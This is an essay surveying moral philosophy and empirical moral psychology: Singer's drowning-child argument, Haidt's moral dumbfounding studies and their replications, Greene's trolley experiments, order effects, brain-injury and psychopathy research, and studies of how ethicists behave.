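Distance doesn't seem to explain why letting a child drown in a nearby pond seems worse than not donating to save a child abroad. If you saw the drowning child on a screen from another continent and could drain the pond by opening a sluice, at the price of a new suit, few people would think you could ignore her because she is far away. The fact that many other people could help the child abroad doesn't seem to explain it either, since you would still have to go into the pond if ten people were standing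 around it doing nothing. Cost seems more promising, because charity evaluators estimate that saving a life takes several thousand dollars, rather than the price of a suit. But most people would also condemn someone who let the child drown to protect a watch worth that much.

Repetition is harder to dismiss, because the pond case involves one rescue, while distant children will need help for the rest of your life. A test case is a man who finds a child drowning in the pond every morning on his way to work. After some years of rescues, he has lost most of his income and every job he has held, and many people would hesitate to say that he must go on. If they are right to hesitate, the total sacrifice matters, and Singer's argument does not show that people must keep giving until they are nearly as poor as those they help, though this does not excuse someone who has never rescued anybody.

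Singer drew a stronger conclusion from the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The pond case does not establish this principle, because narrower ones also explain why you must save the child. Someone could instead avoid the conclusion by denying that he must save the child, which is consistent, but hardly anyone finds it believable.

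A more careful critic can question the test itself. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who finds the boy drowning and watches. Both seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Shelly Kagan called this reasoning the "additive fallacy", because a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in another. Distance might likewise matter only in combination with something else, such as the presence of other helpers. This weakens Singer's argument without refuting it. A person who wants to keep his money on these grounds still has to say which combination matters, and accept that if his own child were in need far away, strangers could refuse to help for the same reason.

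### Whether being systematic requires a written rule

Suppose a tenants' committee with no rule about auditions lets a cellist practise until ten in the week before one. A month later, a pianist asks for the same permission before an examination. If the committee refuses because the pianist can retake the examination, it must also refuse the cellist when she can repeat an audition. The members are applying the reasons they state to similar cases, although they could not have written the rule down beforehand. Sunstein finds the same combination in law, where a lawyer can always look for a difference between two cases but judges must still be consistent in practice.

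Written rules about noise let people plan their evenings, and they make it harder for a committee to favor a friend by inventing a difference between the friend's application and others. These are good reasons to have such rules, but they do not show that a decision made without a rule is arbitrary.

Extreme particularism would still undermine this kind of consistency. If a reason in one case implied nothing about the next, the committee could refuse the pianist by citing any difference between the cases, and she would have no grounds to object. A reason need not always count in the same direction, but if one that counted in an earlier case doesn't count in hers, the committee owes her an explanation. Ross and Cullity can both accept this.

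Sartre's student could have met the same standard. If he stayed because his mother had nobody else, he would have to reconsider if his aunt moved in, and he could not call a friend a coward who stayed home for the same reason. He would not have to condemn a friend in his position who left for England, because either choice may have been rationally permissible.

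## Experiments on how people reach moral judgements

Psychologists have tried to discover how often people reach moral judgements by reasoning, and how often they judge first and look for reasons afterwards. For example, a tenants' committee may say it let a cellist practise late because she had an audition, but perhaps the members simply like her and would have found another reason even without the audition.

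The answer would not settle whether the judgements are good, because the audition may justify the committee's decision even if the members acted out of fondness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* adds that an unconscious process may still be rational, since people do simple sums without noticing any steps.

Saunders (2015) points out in *What Is Moral Reasoning?* that psychologists also disagree about what counts as reasoning. Jonathan Haidt defines it as intentional, effortful and conscious. Monica Bucciarelli and her colleagues include any systematic process that draws conclusions from premises, even an unconscious one. A snap judgement about the cellist could be a product of reasoning in Bucciarelli's sense but not in Haidt's, so the two could disagree about the role of reasoning while agreeing about the mental process that produced the judgement.

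### Haidt's social intuitionist model

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg dominated research on moral judgement. He asked boys and young men about dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and ranked their explanations by sophistication. He assumed that they had reached their answers by reasoning.

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that the explanations usually come too late to have produced the answers. On his *social intuitionist model*, a moral judgement typically comes from an intuition, a sudden sense that something is good or bad, without awareness of weighing evidence. People start to reason when someone asks them to justify the judgement, and then they act like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. The model is "social" because one person's reasons can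 give another a new intuition. If a neighbour tells the driver about the cellist's audition, the driver may suddenly see her as desperate rather than selfish. Haidt accepted that people sometimes reason privately to a new judgement, but thought this was rare.

Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that people who believe life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and they concluded that the belief shapes the judgement. Jonathan Haidt replied that people may adopt the belief because they already oppose abortion. He and two colleagues had also asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Whether people said they would be bothered by watching an act predicted their condemnation of it better than whether they thought it was harmful. But Haidt's objection to Turiel also applies to this result, since people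 may be bothered by an act because they already think it is wrong.

Haidt's most famous evidence came from interviews with about thirty undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported them in *Moral dumbfounding*, which appeared in a departmental series at Lund University, not in a peer-reviewed journal. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students discussed the Heinz dilemma, a story about cannibalism and a story about incest. The experimenters also invited them to drink juice into which someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign a paper giving away their souls after death. The experimenters expected students to reason about Heinz, but to reject the other acts without being able to explain why.

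In the incest story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, choose to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. When students condemned the siblings, the interviewer argued against each reason they gave. Only 20 per cent of the students said at the start that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and 32 per cent said so at the end. Many of the others ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, which Haidt and his colleagues called *moral dumbfounding*.

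Haidt said that his model describes how people make moral judgements, not how they ought to make them, and he warned that following intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy. According to Saunders, however, he and Fredrik Björklund later argued that reasons cannot support some moral judgements better than others. The interviews do not support that conclusion, because even if a student cannot defend a verdict to a determined interviewer, someone else might be able to.

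Haidt also relied on evidence that people often reason towards conclusions they already favour. *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most of this evidence concerns people's views of themselves, such as how healthy or clever they are, whereas moral judgements often concern strangers. But people's moral views also affect how they assess other things, including whether a legal procedure was fair.

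### Whether dumbfounded people have reasons

The interviewer treated it as settled that Julie and Mark came to no harm, but the students may not have believed this. Royzman, Kim and Leeman tested this possibility in three small studies of undergraduates, reported in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

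In the second study, Royzman and his colleagues interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. The interviewer then insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 21 changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one of their reasons, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They resembled Haidt's dumbfounded students, but none of the 21 had come to believe that the siblings' act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

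The third study followed 53 students over a semester. Only 14 accepted both that the siblings had suffered no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if nobody is harmed, and only four of those 14 condemned the siblings. In later interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her view about harmless acts, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last kept his verdict and could not or would not resolve the inconsistency. Royzman and colleagues concluded that one of the 53 students was dumbfounded.

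Royzman and his colleagues also found that students' disgust no longer predicted their verdicts after taking account of whether students believed the relationship would survive. This counts against the idea that condemnation comes directly from disgust. But the researchers acknowledge that people may infer harm from wrongness. If so, a student who has already condemned the siblings might expect them to suffer for that reason. Her expectation would then support her judgement without having caused it.

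In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues developed this objection by imagining a man who refuses to go swimming because drying off is too much trouble. When his friend mentions that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, he says "exactly!", although the crowd played no part in his decision. Similarly, people who agree with a principle when a researcher shows it to them may not have used it to reach their judgement. McHugh and his colleagues therefore discounted a participant's claim to be dumbfounded only if the participant had both agreed with a principle and mentioned it unprompted.

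In their first study, 20 of 110 people chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." By Royzman's criteria, only 14 of the 110 could count as dumbfounded, and none of them had chosen that answer. But his criteria also excluded 12 of the 22 people who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong, because those 12 had agreed with principles that would condemn the siblings. Agreeing with a principle is therefore poor evidence that someone is using it. The revised criteria raised the number who could count as dumbfounded from 14 to 52, and eight of the 52, or 15 per cent, had said they had no reason.

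Two further studies, with 111 and 502 participants, tested whether people applied their views about harm consistently. Hardly anyone who worried about the risk to Julie and Mark also condemned boxing and contact sports. Under criteria that took this inconsistency into account, 14 and 20 per cent of eligible participants were dumbfounded. The consistency test is crude, because someone may think that athletes have better reasons to risk injury than the siblings had to risk their relationship. McHugh and his colleagues accept that people may rely on narrower principles about harm. But in the largest study, nine of 84 people were dumbfounded even under Royzman's criteria. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than the original interviews suggested, and people gave reasons more often than they admitted having none.

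*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), an earlier paper from the same research group, reports similar figures. Participants admitted having no reason in 17 per cent of interview responses, and the rates in two computer-based studies were 20 and 16 per cent. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the research beyond Western countries. About half of 42 Chinese students and 89 of 181 Indian participants said, for at least one of four stories, that they had no reason for their verdict.

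Of the Indian participants, 26 per cent were dumbfounded by a dilemma about killing one person to save five, and 18 per cent by the incest story. Disgust can hardly explain this difference. McHugh and his colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repeated experience, much as they learn to classify anything else, and that they struggle to give reasons when they have seldom discussed an act. They note that in 2016 a Scottish parliamentary committee took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults.

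According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund reported that a distracting mental task made people more dumbfounded but did not change their judgements. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in its title. That later study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. These results suggest that finding reasons takes effort that making the judgement does not. But people may still have followed a rule when they made the judgement, just as most English speakers know that "a red big bus" sounds wrong although few could state the rule about the order of adjectives.

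### Greene's trolley studies

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene gave reasoning a larger role than Haidt did. He studied the *trolley problem*, a pair of cases that philosophers had discussed for decades. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man, although either act would kill one person and save five.

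In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered sixty dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. Dilemmas like the footbridge case, in which the agent directly attacks somebody, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, whereas those like the switch case produced more in areas associated with working memory. Greene explained the difference with a *dual-process theory*, in which an automatic emotional response makes people reject pushing the man, and slower, controlled reasoning favours saving the greater number. In *Our multi-system moral psychology* (2010), Cushman, Young and Greene expanded this into an account in which several mental systems contribute to moral judgement.

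The early evidence was weaker than it looked. Brain areas associated with emotion also do other things, so activity in them does not prove that a person is feeling anything. The 2001 paper also reported that people took longer to approve of direct attacks than to reject them, which suggested that they had to overcome an impulse. Greene later accepted a correction by Jonathan McGuire and his colleagues, who reanalysed the data and traced the difference to a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the attack, such as one about killing an unpleasant boss.

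A better test is to interfere with people's reasoning and see whether their judgements change. In 2008 Greene's group gave about eighty students difficult dilemmas while numbers moved across the screen, and told them to press a button whenever they saw a 5. The distraction added less than a second to the time students took to judge in favour of saving more lives, and did not slow the opposite judgements. That fits the theory, but the students favoured saving more lives just as often with the distraction as without it. The result is therefore evidence that controlled thinking plays some part in these judgements, but it does not show that people need it to reach them.

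Bence Bago and Wim De Neys later found stronger evidence against the idea that people first reject the sacrifice and then reason themselves into accepting it. They asked people to answer immediately, under time pressure and while remembering a pattern, and then let them reconsider. Most people whose final choice was to save more lives had already made that choice in their first answer. So it may be as intuitive that five deaths are worse than one as it is that you must not push people off bridges.

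Accepting the sacrifice of one person to save several does not make someone a utilitarian. Guy Kahane and his colleagues found that people who approved of such killings were not generally more concerned to help distant strangers. Some may approve because killing troubles them less, a possibility also raised by studies of psychopathy and of brain-injured patients.

In a 2009 experiment, Greene's group varied the details of the footbridge case. When the agent pushed the man with bare hands, 31 per cent of participants approved, and 33 per cent approved when the agent used a pole. When the agent instead used a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, 59 per cent approved if the agent stood on the bridge and 63 per cent if the agent was some distance away. Touching the man and being near him seem to matter very little. People object mainly to what Greene called *personal force*, the force of the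 agent's own muscles. The group also found that personal force matters mostly when the agent uses the victim as a means to save the others, rather than harming him as a side effect. In 2022 a collaboration tested more than 27,000 people in 45 countries and found the effect of personal force in every broad cultural group. The evidence that personal force matters more when the agent uses the victim as a means was less clear outside the West.

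### Order and wording

In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of cases, including versions of the switch and footbridge cases, to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, to other academics and to members of the public. They varied the order of the cases. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly, as if they were trying to be consistent. The philosophers were as susceptible to this as the other groups, although moral philosophers might be expected to know which features of these cases matter.

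Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked the philosophers about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to use the same harm as a means. Which case the philosophers had seen first also affected how likely they were to endorse the doctrine. Some had apparently used the principle to defend verdicts that the order had influenced. This is better evidence of reasoning after the fact than most of the dumbfounding interviews, because the experimenters controlled the order and could see its effect on the stated principle.

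In 2015 the same researchers repeated the test and added a dilemma by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 people, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, people preferred the certain programme by three to one, but the preference almost exactly reversed when the descriptions gave the number of people who would *die*. Philosophers showed this effect too. Making them pause and think about other ways of describing the case did not help, and even those who claimed expertise on the issue were no more consistent.

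These studies do not show that moral judgements in general are unstable. The trolley cases and the disease dilemma are difficult, and researchers chose them because people's answers were known to vary. A reader might also learn something from the first case that reasonably affects her view of the second, but she would then have to explain why someone who read them in reverse should end up with a different principle. Order effects are a particular problem for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher may keep her judgement about the first case fixed and revise the others. She can at least work through the cases in several orders and trust only the verdicts that stay the same.

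Some other evidence that irrelevant factors influence moral judgements is less reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article describes experiments in which people made harsher moral judgements at a dirty desk or after a bitter drink. But in 2020 eleven laboratories repeated the bitter-drink experiment with more than a thousand participants and found no effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin had already combined many studies of disgust unrelated to the act being judged, and found a very small average effect that disappeared when they allowed for unpublished studies that had found none.

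The same article mentions a study of Israeli parole boards, which granted parole more often just after meals. Critics pointed out that the boards did not hear cases in random order. Prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, tended to come just before the breaks. The evidence that order and wording affect judgements about trolley and disease cases is much stronger than the evidence for the effects of hunger and dirty desks.

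### When reasoning changes people's judgements

If reasoning only defended judgements that people had already made, good arguments should persuade them no more often than bad ones. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tested this in 2012 by giving people the story of Julie and Mark with either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, and that the siblings had removed this danger by using contraception. The weak argument was that their act increased love in the world.

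When people had to answer immediately, the quality of the argument made no clear difference. When they had to wait two minutes first, those given the strong argument judged the siblings less harshly than those given the weak one. This fits Haidt's model if the argument simply caused a new intuition. But participants responded more to a good argument than to a poor one, and only when they had time to think, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning. The experiment had only a few dozen people in each condition, and it does not show how often people reflect like this when they aren't made to wait.

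In a study published in 2020, Sydney Levine and her colleagues tested whether people judge an action by considering what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it did. They described a lake where a new hook would let people catch more fish. A few people could use it safely, but if many did, the fish would die out. The researchers varied how many fishermen *wanted* to use the hook and asked participants to judge one man who used it. Participants judged him more harshly when many others were interested, and children showed a similar pattern. His effect on the lake doesn't explain the difference, because his fishing did no harm in either case. Nor does a rule against the hook, because it would condemn him equally in both.

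The results fit a model in which people ask what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the same felt free to do it. The model resembles Kant's test of universal law but avoids one of that test's odd results, because it permits a cellist to practise at seven in an empty office when almost nobody else wants the room. The model predicts people's judgements, but this doesn't show that they consciously work through these steps. Even if they do, someone can still ask why a harmless act should be wrong because many other people would like to do it.

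In 2019 Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman tried to make people reason impartially, in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In the footbridge case, they first asked people what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, and then asked whether it was acceptable to push the man. People who had done this exercise were more likely to approve than people who had not. They were also more likely to favour saving more lives in a medical dilemma and in a question about self-driving cars, and to choose a more effective charity when real money was at stake. Further experiments suggested that simply thinking about probabilities, or imagining someone else's perspective, did not explain the effect.

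The researchers called this a "veil of ignorance", after Rawls, but the assumption of equal chances comes from Harsanyi's observer. That assumption largely determines the answer, because if you have five chances in six of being on the track and one in six of being the man on the bridge, you will probably want someone to push him. The experiments show that the exercise changes people's judgements, but whether it improves them depends on whether equal chances are the right way to represent fairness.

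There is better reason to think the exercise improves judgements when people have a stake in the result. During the Covid pandemic, Huang, Greene and colleagues asked who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants tended to oppose giving priority to younger patients, but favoured it after considering what they would want if they did not know their own age. Someone may still believe that every patient has an equal claim, but if people's ages had been affecting their answers, the exercise removed that influence.

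Simpler ways of reducing self-interest bias have had less success. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports five preregistered studies of how people judge moral character when they stand to benefit. Making people accountable for their judgements did not consistently reduce the bias. Teaching them about it reduced it in the first study but not in the fifth.

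### Whether the experiments discredit moral intuitions

Greene and Peter Singer think that findings about the trolley problem should change what people believe about right and wrong. They distinguish judgements that favour the best overall result from *deontological* judgements, which appeal to duties and rights and forbid some acts whatever the result. In 2005 Singer argued that people recoil from pushing the man because their ancestors lived in small groups where violence was always at close range. Nobody had switches then, so people did not evolve a similar response to diverting trolleys. Singer saw no moral importance in whether someone kills by a method that was available a million years ago. With Greene's later findings about personal force, the argument runs roughly as follows:

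1. People judge pushing the man more harshly than opening a trapdoor under him because they respond emotionally to personal force.
2. Whether a killing involves personal force makes no moral difference.
3. So this emotional response depends on something that has no moral importance.
4. So the intuition that pushing is worse deserves little trust.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker objected that arguments of this kind depend on a premise like the second, which no experiment can supply. To accept it, people have to consider killings with and without personal force and judge that the difference does not matter. That judgement is a moral intuition of the same kind that philosophers have always used. Berker also argued that the brain scans add nothing to the argument, because it depends on which features people respond to, not on which part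 of the brain responds to them.

Greene replied with an example about juries. Suppose researchers discover that jurors sentence black defendants more harshly than white defendants for the same crime. The claim that race should not affect the sentence is a moral one, and the researchers did not discover it. But nearly everyone already accepts it, and without the research nobody would know that the sentences were unfair. An experiment can therefore give people good reason to distrust a judgement if they already agree that what influenced it is irrelevant.

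This is a good reply, and it helps to explain why the order effects are so troubling. No moral theory implies that diverting a trolley is worse if you have just read about a footbridge. Personal force is a little different. Few philosophers would say that using your own muscles makes a harm worse, but many think it wrong to use a person as a means, and the agent who pushes the man does that. The agent who opens the trapdoor does it too, yet about six people in ten approved of opening the trapdoor. Anyone who approves of that but condemns pushing needs another difference between the two acts, and may not find one. This argument does not apply to the other four in ten, who also condemned opening the trapdoor.

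Even where the argument works, it shows only that two verdicts are inconsistent. Someone who decides that personal force is irrelevant could either approve of pushing the man or condemn opening the trapdoor. Judith Thomson, who helped make the trolley problem famous, eventually decided that a bystander may not even divert the trolley.

Singer distrusts the reluctance to push, so he needs a reason to trust the preference for saving five. He suggested that evolution would have favoured concern for relatives and allies, not for strangers in general, so the judgement that five deaths are worse than one is more likely to come from reason. But people may have extended an evolved sympathy to strangers, just as they may have extended an evolved horror of violence into a belief in rights. The origins of the two judgements do not show which extension was a mistake.

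## Clinical cases, field studies and surveys

Joshua Greene thinks an emotional response stops most people from pushing the man off the footbridge. If he is right, people who lack that response should be more willing to push him. Experimenters cannot test this by removing a volunteer's capacity for guilt, but some people have lost that capacity through brain injury.

### Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

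The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, helps produce emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six people in whom a burst artery or tumour surgery had damaged this area on both sides of the brain in adulthood. Clinical ratings based on interviews and relatives' reports showed that five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had a milder loss. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and people with such injuries can usually still state their society's moral rules.

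The researchers compared the patients with twelve healthy people and twelve people with injuries elsewhere in the brain. Everyone answered questions about fifty scenarios. The groups gave similar answers when a scenario raised no moral question or described indirect harm, as in the switch case. When the agent would harm someone directly, the odds that a patient accepted the harm were 2.8 times the odds for a healthy person and 3.3 times the odds for someone with an injury elsewhere in the brain.

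The patients still cared whether people get hurt. They all refused to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, and they rejected every other harm that the comparison groups almost unanimously rejected. They differed from those groups over harder choices, such as whether to smother your own baby to save a group of people. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients, lacking the usual emotional reaction, relied on explicit rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. But these rules conflict in the hard cases, so the suggestion does not explain why the patients so often chose to save more people.

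A brain injury can provide evidence that a scan cannot, because an emotion that appears on a scan may be the result of a judgement rather than its cause. Still, six patients are very few. The researchers also asked "Would you … in order to …?", so some answers may express what a patient felt able to do rather than what he thought was right.

The review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that two other groups later found that such patients more readily endorse harming one person for the benefit of several. Sweating is a sign of emotional arousal, and healthy people who sweat more while considering a dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm. The patients show no such response before endorsing it. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite pattern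 in people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients were more aroused than healthy people and rejected harmful actions more often.

Patients with ventromedial injuries are not coldly rational. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. These patients turn down unfair offers more often than other people do, which costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues explain that the injury weakens concern for others but leaves anger poorly controlled. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that players of the game win or lose real money, whereas nobody knows what the patients would do on a real footbridge.

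The patients had also learned right from wrong before they were injured. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar injuries before they were sixteen months old. Both lied and stole without apparent remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they reasoned about moral problems much as young children do. Perhaps people need certain feelings to acquire moral understanding but can keep much of it if they lose those feelings later, though two cases are too few to establish this.

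### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Psychologists usually assess it in prisoners with a checklist devised by Robert Hare. The checklist gives points for a varied criminal record, so people who score highly behave badly partly by definition. Researchers have to test separately whether they also misunderstand morality.

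In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter, a test that Elliot Turiel had developed for children. It measures whether people distinguish *conventional* rules, which an authority can change, from *moral* ones, which it can't. By the age of four, most children say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. The non-psychopathic offenders also drew the distinction, but the psychopaths treated the two kinds of rule alike.

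*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) notes that Blair's psychopaths tended to deny that *any* of the acts would become acceptable with permission. This is the opposite of the mistake some philosophers inferred, which was that psychopaths regard hurting someone as no worse than double-parking. One explanation is that someone who feels no empathy cannot see why a victim's suffering matters regardless of the rules. Another is that prisoners who hope for release condemn everything on the list to look respectable.

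In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 offenders how many acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asked which ones these were, so nobody could do well by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. Since the method differed from Blair's, this does not prove that his ten psychopaths answered dishonestly. But the sample was over five times as large, and the result removes much of the reason to think that psychopaths cannot recognise a moral wrong.

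The test may also be less informative than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* mentions a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones when the examples were equally serious.

Other tests have given conflicting results. One study found that psychopaths attend more than other people to threats to their own interests when reasoning about dilemmas, two found no association, and one found that psychopaths reasoned better than other people. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation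 in either. The "unusual" choices were those that saved the greater number, which many philosophers would defend.

Averages may hide some larger effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy had opposite associations with moral decisions, which could partly cancel out in a total score. But an earlier review by Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgement seem subtle, much more so than their conduct would suggest.

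### Whether psychopaths are irrational

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement rests on feeling rather than on reason alone, and many of them have used psychopaths as evidence:

1. If reason were enough for morality, anyone who reasoned well would recognise moral requirements and respond to them.
2. Psychopaths reason about as well as other people.
3. They do not respond to moral requirements.
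4. They lack empathy and guilt, so these feelings are probably what they are missing.

In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) rejects the second step and argues that psychopaths' *practical* reason is impaired. A card game designed by Joseph Newman and his colleagues in the 1980s illustrates the kind of impairment she means. Players win on nine of the first ten cards, eight of the next ten, and so on until they lose every time, but they may stop whenever they like. Psychopathic prisoners played too long and lost more money than other prisoners. When the game made them pause and look at their results after each card, they stopped at about the same point as the others.

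This is a real failure of instrumental rationality, but it is hard to see how it explains cruelty. Many people gamble badly or abandon their plans without becoming violent. A psychopath who learned to pause before every decision might still embezzle money, but more carefully. Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues more generally that calling such people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. The description does not fit the evidence well if "irrational" means bad at pursuing one's ends, and it assumes what the rationalist has to prove if the word just means unmoved by other people's interests.

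Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists should instead accept that psychopaths' main deficit is emotional and argue that feelings are part of how people respond to reasons. He draws on work by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could discuss a decision intelligently and still choose disastrously. Someone who knows he will regret a loan but feels no alarm as he signs for it may be failing to respond to a reason not to take it. This is a better defence of rationalism, but it concedes much of the sentimentalist view because it makes reason depend on feeling.

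Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also finds the evidence compatible with rationalism. In earlier work, she compared psychopaths with autistic people, who may find it hard to tell what others are feeling but are often very conscientious. She argued that if empathy were the source of morality, autistic people should have trouble with morality too. Sentimentalists can reply that autistic people usually do care about distress they know about, whereas psychopaths can recognise distress and not care.

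The newer findings make psychopaths weaker evidence for both sides. If psychopaths know roughly as well as anyone which acts are wrong, they are not evidence that moral *judgement* requires feeling. They resemble the person who sincerely agrees that she ought to stop playing the cello but feels no motivation to stop, which counts against the theory that moral judgements motivate by their nature. Defenders of that theory used to cite Blair and reply that psychopaths repeat moral words without understanding them, but that reply is now harder to defend.

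Psychopaths still cast some doubt on the claim that acting wrongly is irrational. Zarpentine uses them against Michael Smith's view that a moral requirement is, by definition, a requirement of reason. If a clear-thinking person can ignore morality without making any error, Smith's definition seems to imply that nothing is morally required. Zarpentine would rather give up the definition than morality. But the argument works only if some psychopaths reason flawlessly, and results from the card game suggest that many of those in prison do not. Those who reason well may be harder to find because they are less likely to get caught.

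### How ethicists behave

Professors of ethics usually have ordinary feelings and spend their working lives reasoning about morality. If such reasoning improves conduct, one might expect them to behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a series of studies, mainly in the United States.

For a paper published in 2014, Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the remaining professors. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the rest. The eight-point gap between the ethicists and the professors outside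 philosophy was small enough to be due to chance.

People may not report their own behaviour honestly, so the researchers also looked for behaviour they could check. They sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of them, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors outside philosophy 58 per cent. According to voting records, ethicists voted about as often as other professors, while political scientists voted somewhat more often. At philosophy conferences, audiences at ethics sessions talked over the speaker and let doors slam about as much as other audiences, although those at sessions on environmental ethics left less litter. In a separate study of academic libraries, Schwitzgebel found that obscure recent books on ethics, which mostly specialists borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing than similar books on other areas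 of philosophy.

None of this shows that studying ethics is useless. People in quit-smoking classes smoke more than average, but the classes don't cause their smoking. People who find it difficult to behave well may be drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it. Most of the behaviour was also minor, and a professor who ignores a student's email may be busy with something more important. Missing books are particularly weak evidence, because nobody knows who took them.

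Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions. Meat was an exception, as ethicists held stricter views on eating it and reported eating less. Reflection may therefore affect some kinds of conduct more than others, but comparing professions cannot separate the effect of reflection from the character of the people who become ethicists.

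### A class on the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for fifty minutes. Schwitzgebel had expected no effect on behaviour, whereas Singer had been arguing against eating meat since the 1970s.

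In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity.

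This is much better evidence than the comparison of professors, because the students did not choose their topic and the receipts do not depend on their honesty. But the receipts covered fewer than half of the students and only their campus purchases, so some may have eaten more meat at home. It is also unclear what changed their behaviour, since footage of a slaughterhouse can put someone off meat without giving them a new argument, and a student may order a salad because classmates are watching.

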